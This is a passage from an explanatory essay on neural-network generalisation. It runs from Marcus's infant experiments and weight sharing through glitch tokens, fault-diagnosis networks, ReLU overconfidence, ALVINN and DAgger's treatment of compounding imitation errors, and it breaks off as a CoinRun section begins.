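In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues continued the dispute by testing seven-month-old infants, who had much less experience of language. They played each infant three-syllable sequences with one of two patterns, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". They generally paid more attention to the pattern they had not heard before. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

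Connectionists accepted that the infants had generalised but disputed the explanation. Old and new sequences might share some property of sound that the experimenters had not controlled, such as a loud syllable followed by two soft ones. Infants might also perceive repetition directly, in which case ordinary statistical learning could explain the result. Others suggested that what the infants had learned before the experiment could explain it. None of these explanations has been demonstrated, but the experiment could not exclude them because it measured attention and not the process behind it.

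Both sides assumed that a network can generalise only if a new input activates some of the same units, at some level, as the training examples did.

### Networks that share weights between positions

Mitchell and Bowers (2021) showed in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* that this assumption was too strong. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. Such networks are common in image recognition, where a dog should be recognised anywhere in the picture. Because the weights are shared, training on a dog at the bottom right also changes how the network handles the top left.

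They repeated the copying test with five-digit binary numbers, training on the 16 even ones and testing on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs, an ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, while a convolutional network copied all of them. Both networks had the same number of inputs and outputs, and neither had a hidden layer. The convolutional network used the same weights for every digit, so the first four digits trained the weights needed to copy the fifth.

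For the infant task, Mitchell and Bowers shared weights between words instead of positions. They recorded where each word occurred in the sequence. In "wo fe wo", the record is 101 for "wo" and 010 for "fe". In "wo fe fe", the record for "fe" is 011. The network applied the same two filters to every word's record, so a filter that responded to 101 could detect an ABA pattern in any words. It classified all the sequences of new words correctly. An ordinary network classified 45% correctly, about the same as guessing.

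Both solutions work because the designers knew which differences should not matter and built that knowledge into the network. The network for copying digits would not have solved the infant task. Mitchell and Bowers described weight sharing and rules with variables as two ways to meet the same requirement. Their result refutes the claim that neural networks as a class cannot generalize beyond the training space, but not Marcus's narrower claim that a network needs suitable built-in structure to do so.

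### How a transformer copies a word

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which also share weights between positions. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an input vector, a list of numbers learned during training. Attention heads then pass information from earlier positions to later ones. Finally, the model compares the resulting vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability of coming next.

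*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Catherine Olsson and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that copy. Such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In "a blicket is a", "blicket" followed the first "a", so the head makes "blicket" more likely to follow the second. These heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where word meanings cannot help. The evidence that they cause the copying is strong for small models and more indirect for large ones.

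In simplified form, when a head copies token j, it gives each candidate token k the score

s_k = u_k · C e_j,

where e_j is the input vector of token j, u_k is the output vector of token k, and C is a matrix of weights in the head. Copying succeeds if token j itself gets the highest score. All tokens use the same C, so what the model learns by copying "rose" and "tulip" also applies to other words. Marcus's proof assumed that each word had to learn its own connections separately, and it does not apply to C.

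This comes close to what Hadley asked for, because the model completes a new pattern without any change to its weights, as a side effect of learning to predict text. Marcus could still answer that attention provides a built-in way to move the contents of one position to another, much like a variable. That describes the architecture fairly, but the head learns to copy through gradient descent rather than being programmed to do so.

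The proof still applies to the vectors e_j and u_j, because they belong to a single token. An invented word like "blicket" rarely causes trouble, since the tokeniser normally splits it into familiar pieces. The equivalent of Marcus's tenth digit would be a token that is in the vocabulary but not in the training text.

### Tokens that language models cannot repeat

Such tokens exist because developers often build the tokeniser from different text than they use to train the model. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges common adjacent pairs into longer tokens. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's data can therefore become a token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front.

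Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find these tokens from a model's weights. If the model stores input and output vectors separately, the input vector of a token that never appears in training changes only through weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays near its starting value, like the weights from Marcus's tenth input. The output vector does change, because the absent token is one of the wrong answers at every step. Training pushes the output vectors of all such tokens in a similar direction, which lets the model give them very low probabilities, just as Marcus's tenth output unit was trained only to stay off.

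Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by these signs and tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that strongly encouraged the model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion. For OLMo, a model with public training data, they could also check how often each token had occurred in that data, and the counts closely matched the signs in the weights.

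The number of under-trained tokens depended heavily on whether the tokeniser and the model were trained on similar text. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser was trained on the same dataset as the model, had 10. OLMo reused that tokeniser with different training text and had 178. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokeniser and had 200, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model. Larger models did not consistently have fewer under-trained tokens. Llama 2 had 32 in the version with 70 billion weights and 20 in the one with 7 billion, while the larger of two Gemma models had 800 and the smaller had 3,161.

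Land and Bartolo also asked commercial models to reformat a list of strings without changing them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many known under-trained tokens. GPT-4o's new tokeniser introduced new problem tokens, which apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

A lack of training may not explain every failure. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that Llama 2 models shared only about a third of their problem tokens, although they had the same tokeniser and training data. Tokeniser design also matters. In *MUTANT* (2025), a small model had far fewer under-trained tokens when the last tenth of its vocabulary was made up of multi-word tokens instead of more word pieces.

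The problem has continued in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites outside reports of such tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In its own tests, 11.86% of the tokens in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 17.17% of those in Llama-3.1-8B's caused some error. Those figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because they include any failure to repeat a token, spell it or count its characters, and a model that copies a token perfectly can still miscount its letters.

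Tang and colleagues then tried a repair that does not change the model's weights. For each problem token, they looked for another way to split the same string into tokens that the model handled correctly. One model responded to "fortawesome", the name of a project that makes icons, as if it were a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer when the string was split differently. The method repaired 85.10% of the problem tokens across ten models, so most of the failures came from the particular token rather than the string it stood for. The repair requires testing every token in advance, which is possible because even Qwen's vocabulary has only 248,320 entries.

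## Fault-diagnosis networks on readings far from their training data

Around 1990, engineers were training backpropagation networks to recognise faults in chemical plants from sensor readings of temperature, pressure and flow. Such a network has one output for normal operation and one for each known fault, and the highest output gives the diagnosis. The readings vary continuously, so nobody can test every combination in advance. Examples of faults are also scarce, because many faults are rare and engineers cannot safely cause them just to record the readings.

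In 1990 Mark Kramer and James Leonard, chemical engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a critical study of fault-diagnosis networks. They found that the networks classified readings arbitrarily in regions without training data and gave no warning that the data were missing. They also pointed out that the distribution of faults could shift after training. For comparison, they considered classifiers based on a new reading's distance from known examples.

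### Dividing lines and distances

Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, illustrated the difference using an example with two measurements and three classes (normal operation and two faults), each with 30 training cases. The backpropagation network used sigmoid units, which turn a weighted sum u into 1/(1 + exp(−u)). With two inputs, each unit switches from off to on across a straight line, and the network combines these lines into boundaries between the classes.

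The lines along which the units divide the plane have no ends, so they also divide regions with no training cases. Far enough out in almost any direction, every unit is almost fully on or off, and the output stops changing. The network may then report "fault 2" for every reading that far out in that direction, only because of which side of the lines it falls on. The boundaries also tended to run close to the edge of a class, so the network could misdiagnose even a slightly unusual reading.

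Leonard and Kramer (1991), in *Radial basis function networks for classifying process faults*, recommended a different type of network. Each hidden unit in a radial basis function network has a centre m, placed in the middle of a group of training cases, and a width c. Its activity depends on the distance between the reading x and the centre:

a = exp(−‖x − m‖² / c²).

A unit's activity is 1 at its centre, 0.37 at a distance of one width and 0.02 at two widths. Kramer counted a reading as novel if no unit's activity reached a cutoff such as 0.5. With that cutoff, a novel reading is more than about 0.83 widths from every centre.

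He had only a weaker check for the backpropagation network. Its outputs should add up to about 1, as probabilities do, so a sum far from 1 indicates too little training data in that region. But a sum close to 1 does not show that there was enough. Most modern classifiers force their outputs to add up to 1, so this check is useless for them.

The change in how often each fault occurred was easier to handle because it is label shift, like the rise of flu in winter. A network trained on 30 examples of each class will overestimate the probability of faults that are rare in the plant. Kramer therefore modeled the readings of each class separately and combined these models with the current frequency of each fault, so that engineers could change the frequencies without retraining.

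### Barnard and Wessels's reply

Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, agreed that the network behaved unsatisfactorily in this application. They attributed this to Kramer and Leonard's use of an interpolating method for a task that, unlike some others, also required extrapolation. In Barnard and Wessels's own simulations, the same type of network performed satisfactorily on suitable tasks.

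This is a fair defence of the network, but it does not help an engineer much. Nobody has recorded the readings that a new fault would produce, so the engineer cannot know beforehand whether the next diagnosis will require the network to extrapolate.

One practical response was to change the inputs. Stanley (1993), in *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, worked with simulated water pipes. He abandoned sigmoid networks early in favor of radial basis networks, because sigmoid networks could give meaningless results outside their training data without any sign of it, and radial basis networks trained about 60 times faster. He then used conservation of mass to compute new inputs. On a pipeline with six flow meters, the flow into each of the five sections between them should equal the flow out. If the second meter reads too high by b, the five differences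 (inflow minus outflow) are (−b, b, 0, 0, 0) at any flow rate, even when the raw readings are far from any training case.

In his tests, Stanley used a related method that adjusts all the readings as little as possible to make them satisfy the equations, and he gave the network these adjustments as input. The network did better with the adjustments than with raw readings when the sensor errors were large compared with the normal noise, and worse when the errors were close in size to the noise.

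In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and flagging any new input where the density is low. In such regions, the network can be badly wrong while barely raising its training error. Bishop studied how the novelty of an input was related to the reliability of the output, and demonstrated his procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

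Density also makes it possible to detect faults without examples of them. Kramer described modelling the readings from normal operation alone and declaring a fault when a reading falls outside, for example, a 95% limit. If the limit encloses 95% of normal readings and the plant produces one reading a minute, there will be about 72 false alarms a day. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* developed related methods for cases where the training data cover only some of the possible faults. Density measures only how unfamiliar a reading is, so a network can still be right about an unfamiliar reading or confuse two familiar faults that look alike.

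### Straight lines beyond the data

Many later networks replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks behave differently far from their data. Take a network with one hidden layer, and move the input away from the origin along a ray, x = tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. The output is

f(tv) = Σ_i c_i max(0, t(w_i · v) + b_i),

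where w_i and b_i are the input weights and bias of hidden unit i, and c_i is its output weight. Once t is large, the sign of each bracket depends only on w_i · v and no longer changes. Some units stay at 0 and the others each contribute a straight line, so their sum is a straight line too. With more layers, the same argument applies to each layer in turn.

This argument shows only that the output becomes linear eventually. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the output becomes nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions there, R² was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their proof covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps, but they found the same pattern in experiments with ordinary networks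 of various depths and widths.

Suppose such a network has learned y = x² from examples between 0 and 2. At x = 2, the edge of the data, the curve has a height of 4 and a slope of 4. If the network continues with that slope, it will predict 36 at x = 10, but the correct value is 100. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

The networks did extrapolate linear functions if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. The error was much larger when some inputs were always positive or when one input never changed. The unchanging input is similar to Marcus's tenth digit. Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolated well when their units applied a function similar to the one being learned. For instance, a network whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic function with two layers, but not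 with four. They concluded that extrapolating successfully in non-linear tasks depends on building the right non-linear steps into the network or its inputs. Stanley's flow equations had served a similar purpose.

### How confidence can approach 100%

A classifier usually converts its output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them:

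p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r).

Only the differences between scores matter. In a ReLU network, each score becomes a straight line far from the origin, so the difference between two scores with different slopes keeps growing with distance.

Suppose a network uses one pressure reading, x, to distinguish normal operation from a single fault, and no training reading was above 4. Suppose also that when x is above 2, the network's score for "normal" is 0.3x and its score for "fault" is 0.8x − 1.

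| Reading | Score for "normal" | Score for "fault" | Confidence in "fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 98.2% |
| 20 | 6 | 15 | 99.99% |

The network's outputs have low confidence for readings like those in its training data, but very high confidence for a reading five times as high as any of them. That reading might come from a broken sensor or from a fault the network has no output for.

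Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input, a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 100% as the input is multiplied by a growing number. The proof requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the rise. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis network's class probabilities become equal far from the data, so with two classes its confidence falls to 50%. This supports Leonard and Kramer's preference for radial basis networks.

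The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. A pressure reading might nearly meet that condition, but a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested image classifiers on random noise, multiplying the pixel values until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Even after they cut the values back to the permitted range, the networks classified about 99% or more of the resulting images with confidence above 95%.

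### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported a seemingly opposite result. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards one constant answer, often close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the proportion of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

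Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell the two apart, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant answer. This trend appeared across eight datasets of images and text, but it did not hold for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are altered to cause errors.

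Their explanation is that training shapes the weights to respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens in the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and their combined contribution is close to the constant answer.

The two results apply to different ways of leaving the training data. Hein and colleagues scaled up an input, which eventually makes the signal stronger. Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs, such as images, whose pattern changed through noise, rotation or a different style. Their theoretical analysis also limits the size of the inputs, so it does not cover indefinite scaling. Even for images, the drift is a tendency and may be far from complete. One of Hein and colleagues' networks, trained on ten classes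 of small photographs, still had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise images, compared with 94.9% on ordinary test photographs.

A network that falls back on a constant answer for unfamiliar readings is not necessarily safe. If 95% of a plant's training cases came from normal operation, a network whose output drifted all the way to the training average would report "normal" with 95% confidence for readings unlike any it had seen. Kang and colleagues made the constant answer a cautious one by training image-classifying networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will decline to answer. These networks declined more often as the images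 became less familiar, while standard classifiers almost never did.

### Whether nearly all prediction is extrapolation

Barnard and Wessels's argument depends on being able to tell interpolation from extrapolation. *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7* (Sarle, 2002), a guide for users of neural networks, distinguishes the two informally by whether there are training cases nearby. By this criterion, even a case in a large hole within the training data may require extrapolation.

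In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun defined a prediction as interpolation if the input lies within the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. They argued that with more than 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull.

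A rough calculation shows why a new input with many measurements is unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. An input inside the hull must lie between the lowest and highest training values on every measurement. With 1,000 training cases, a new case from the same distribution stays within that range on one measurement with probability 999/1,001, or 99.8%. For 3,072 independent measurements, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the probability of staying within the range on all of them is only about 0.2%. Real pixels are not independent, which raises the probability, but being inside the hull is a much stricter condition than being within each range.

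*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even without distribution shift. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concluded that the hull is useless as a test once there are more dimensions than examples. Reducing the number of dimensions does not necessarily remove the need to extrapolate. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classification still required significant extrapolation after a network had reduced each image to 64 numbers, although it described its extent as limited.

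These results weaken the hull definition more than the old distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. A new photograph of a cat and an image of random noise both lie outside the hull, but an image classifier usually gets the photograph right. Balestriero and colleagues themselves questioned whether the definition indicates how well a network will generalise. The definition can also be too broad, since it counts points in a large gap in the middle of the data as interpolation. The support of the training distribution is a better guide, because it includes a new photograph from the same source even if that photograph lies outside the hull of the training sample. But engineers cannot determine the support from a finite sample, so they may still be unable to tell whether a new reading lies within it.

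### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's confidence

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs, so a threshold on confidence can detect them. Hein and colleagues tested this on their network, which sorted photographs into ten classes. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the network's ordinary test images and counted how many images from other sources it also accepted. They then trained the network further to give every class the same probability on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible, and repeated the test.

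| Images from other sources | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Photographs from a related set with 100 classes | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% |

The additional training did not reduce accuracy on the original task. It nearly solved the problem of detecting noise and greatly improved the detection of house numbers, but made almost no difference for photographs that looked more like the training images. The equivalent in a plant would be a detector that catches a dead sensor but misses a new fault whose readings resemble those of a known one.

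Density models have not been a reliable alternative for images. Hein and colleagues cite two 2018 studies in which these models assigned high density to images from outside their training distribution.

These figures come from small image classifiers and do not measure the detection abilities of large pretrained models. Kang and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and found the same drift towards a constant answer when it classified unfamiliar text. But DistilBERT is a compressed version of an older model, far smaller than the language models of 2026. It also assigned each text to one of a fixed list of classes, whereas a model that writes free text has no single confidence score for its whole answer.

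## ALVINN, a driving network trained only on good driving

Unlike a fault-diagnosis network, a network that steers a vehicle influences its own inputs, because every turn of the wheel changes what the camera records next. Dean Pomerleau described an early network of this kind in *ALVINN* (1989). The name stands for "Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network", and the vehicle was the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University.

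The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated images of roads. It steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. However, generating the images took about six hours of computing, and differences between the simulated and real roads often led to poor driving. For example, Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on simulated roads with gentle bends steered poorly at a sharp one.

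### Learning from a human driver

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a human's driving instead of simulated roads. He also made the network much smaller, with 4,950 weights. A program reduced each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which fed five hidden units and then 30 output units representing steering directions from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn.

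The target for each image was a hill of activity around the correct steering direction,

x_i = exp(−d_i² / 10),

where d_i is the distance of output unit i from the correct direction, counted in units. A unit exactly at the correct direction has a target of 1, its neighbours have 0.90 and the next ones 0.67. Two slightly different road images therefore require only slightly different outputs. When the network drove, the centre of its hill gave the steering direction, which could lie between two units.

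A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the on-board computer trained the network to reproduce the driver's steering. After about five minutes, the network could drive the same road by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including parts of the road that were not used in training. Pomerleau trained separate networks this way for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

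### What five minutes of driving left out

A good driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the camera never records the road from near its edge or at an odd angle. A network driving by itself will sometimes drift off-centre and receive images outside the support of the training distribution, for which it has no examples of correct steering. A more careful driver would have stayed closer to the centre, so the training data would have included even fewer off-centre views.

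The order of the images caused a different problem. Backpropagation adjusts the same weights for every image. On a long straight stretch, the correct answer is always "straight ahead", so no example preserves the weights that produce turns. If training ended on such a stretch, the network could lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight everywhere. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old and new examples during training usually prevents it, but a camera on a moving van records images in the order they appear along the road.

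Pomerleau discovered a further problem on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The network easily learned to drive the road in one direction, but swerved from side to side on the way back. He found that its hidden units detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The network had used the ditch as a shortcut, just as networks that read X-rays later used hospital-specific features.

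### Shifted images and a balanced buffer

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why he did not have the driver swerve on purpose to provide examples of recovery. Someone would have had to switch off training each time the van left the centre of the road, or the network would have learned to swerve too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different conditions, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

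Instead, a program made the missing images from the real ones. It turned each camera image into 14 more in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off its true heading. The program assumed that the ground was flat and used the camera's known position and angle to calculate where each patch of ground would appear from the new position.

Each new image also needed a new steering direction. The program chose the arc that would bring the van from its imagined position to the point the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance l ahead. If driving straight on for that distance would leave the van a distance d to the side of the point, the radius of the arc is

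r = (l² + d²) / (2d).

Suppose the driver was going straight, l is 10 metres and the new image places the van 0.6 metres too far to the right. Then d is 0.6 metres and the radius is about 84 metres, a gentle turn to the left.

The original image and its 14 copies then replaced 15 of the 200 examples in a buffer, and the program ran one round of backpropagation on the whole buffer. Each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so on a long straight stretch, new images mostly displaced other images of straight driving, and the examples of curves stayed in the buffer.

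Pomerleau also tried other replacement rules. One discarded the examples with the lowest error, which kept the difficult images, but some of these were difficult only because the driver had briefly steered the wrong way. In a later version, the program chose replacements that kept the average steering direction of the buffer as close as possible to straight ahead.

Pomerleau compared three networks on a 100-metre section of a bicycle path, after a training run that had ended in a long right turn. Each network received the same number of images during training, so only the distribution of the images differed.

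| Training images | Average position of the van | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side | – |
| Shifted and rotated copies added | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Copies and buffer | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The first network had learned to turn right. Training with the copies kept the second network on the road but left it with a bias to the right. Adding the buffer almost removed that bias. In a separate test on the same path, when it had fewer fallen leaves, a network trained with both the copies and the buffer had a standard deviation of 7.2 cm, compared with 5.5 cm for a human driver.

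The remedy could introduce a shortcut. Moving the imagined van to the right exposed a strip of ground that the camera had not recorded, and the program had to fill it in. The first method smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, so it reliably indicated the correct steering, and the network came to rely on it. Real camera images contain no smears, so the network drove badly. Pomerleau then extended the lines in the direction of the road, which reduced the steering error on 100 real images by 37%.

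Shifting images could not solve the ditch problem, because the ditch moves with the road and stays on the same side of it. To address it, Pomerleau recommended training in more varied conditions.

### Passing cars and guardrails

ALVINN's training runs lasted only a few minutes, so they also missed rare events. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, noted that a typical four-minute run includes few or no passing cars, and that a network could steer erratically when one appeared. On one highway, the strip of grass on the left was a reliable guide to steering throughout the two miles of training. When a guardrail replaced the grass, the network's steering error more than doubled.

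To solve this, Pomerleau added artificial objects to most of the training images without changing the correct steering direction. These were patches of uniform brightness, placed mostly near the upper corners, where guardrails and passing cars appear. Random noise on individual pixels had made the driving worse, because it hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible.

A network trained without the patches drove for about four miles before the concrete barriers on a bridge made it swerve. With the patches, a network trained on a two-mile stretch drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour. The run ended when the road's width changed, a difference the patches did not simulate.

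More driving data might not have had the same effect. Bridges are so rare on a highway that a network can lower its average error by always relying on the grass, even if it makes large errors on the few images without it. The artificial patches made such images common enough to affect the average error.

### How small errors add up

ALVINN's drift from the centre of the road is an example of a general problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action for each state, such as a steering direction for each camera image. Ordinary training measures the policy's errors on states the expert reached, but in use the policy's own actions determine which states come next. The developer cannot collect examples from the resulting distribution beforehand, because it depends on the policy that training will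 produce.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the expert's states, averaged over the steps. Let e_t be the error rate at step t, so that e_1 + … + e_T = eT. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the same actions as the expert and stays among familiar states. The probability that the first mistake occurs at step t is therefore at most e_t. After that, the policy may be in states without training examples and, in the worst case, get every remaining step wrong. Counting step t itself, that makes T − t + 1 mistakes, so

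expected mistakes ≤ Σ_t e_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t e_t = eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be eT = 1.

A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps rules out nothing, but a policy can reach it. For example, a policy that is always wrong on the expert's first state and right on the other 99 has an average error of 1%, but it leaves the expert's path at once and may never return. If the error rate is instead 1% at every step, the sum over e_t gives at most 50.5 expected mistakes, even if the policy never recovers from its first one.

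The outcome is much better if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that if a single wrong action never adds more than u to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the policy's total extra loss is at most uTe. With u = 3 and the same numbers as before, this bound is 3. But here e is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and that rate can't be measured from recordings of the expert. A human driver can easily correct a drift of half a metre, so u is small on an ordinary road, but ALVINN needed training images of such drifts to benefit from this.

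### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing examples. The expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recording. The policy then performs the task while the expert indicates the correct action for each state it reaches. The developer adds these states and actions to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the cycle. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also share control in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one would never visit.

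Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. When they trained a policy only on a human player's laps, adding more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which combined several policies at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

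Super Mario Bros. gave an even clearer example of a state missing from the training data. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck directly in front of one, where the expert had never been. With DAgger, the policy got stuck there in early rounds, received the correct action and learned to jump. The best DAgger policy travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

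DAgger's guarantee avoids the T² term, but it assumes that some available policy can fit the expert's answers on all the collected states. The method also requires an expert who can answer for many unusual states, and it lets a half-trained policy act, which is harmless in a video game but could cause an accident on a road. Pomerleau's shifted images were an easier substitute because he could calculate both the view from an off-centre van and the correct steering, but most tasks have no such formula.

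### From steering to writing

The same mismatch occurs when a language model generates text. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from earlier tokens that people wrote. When it generates an answer, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

Ross and colleagues cite a constructed sequence task in which each prediction depends on the previous output. In this task, a model that is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous output makes about 29 mistakes over 100 steps when it uses its own previous output.

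The effect was small in their own test on handwritten words. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, always the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which also trained the classifier on its own earlier guesses, raised it to 85.5%. A wrong guess did limited damage because the classifier still had the image of the next letter. A language model has no such independent evidence for the next word, although it can use the user's question and the rest of the text.

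### When errors compound less, and when they compound more

The eT² bound takes the error rate as given and does not show how quickly more demonstrations reduce that rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models use the same loss in pretraining. They analysed whole demonstrations instead of separate steps. If a policy has a 1% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in 100 steps, it makes at most 1 mistake on average, even if every step after a departure is wrong.

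They proved that if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². The result requires the policy to use the same weights at every step, as neural networks normally do, and some setting of those weights to reproduce the expert exactly. Under these conditions, consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations can still grow with T².

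Foster and colleagues tested this by varying the length of several tasks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the policies worse relative to the expert. In a simplified test of text generation, length also made little difference, though results were less uniform. They still accepted that imitation is often unstable in practice and that consulting the expert probably helps, but they thought existing theory was too coarse to explain why.

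One possible reason is that robots choose from a continuous range of actions. A language model can select exactly the token a person would have written, but a network's steering angle will almost always be slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in physical systems that appear easy to control. A deviation that grew by 10% at each step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. For discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the eT² bound. Exponential growth is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking task did not show it even though its actions were continuous.

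*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also proved that plain imitation avoids compounding errors if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. ALVINN's shifted images similarly spread the training examples around the driver's path. The theory therefore supports either widening the demonstrations beforehand or collecting corrections for the states that the policy actually reaches.

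### CoinRun: the right skills and the wrong goal

Unlike DAgger, reinforcement learning needs no expert. An agent acts, and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. The agent learns from its own mistakes, so its training data include the states they lead to. This still does not prepare it for a change in the environment itself.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to test whether agents could handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels, and agents trained on enough of them played almost perfectly on levels they had not seen.

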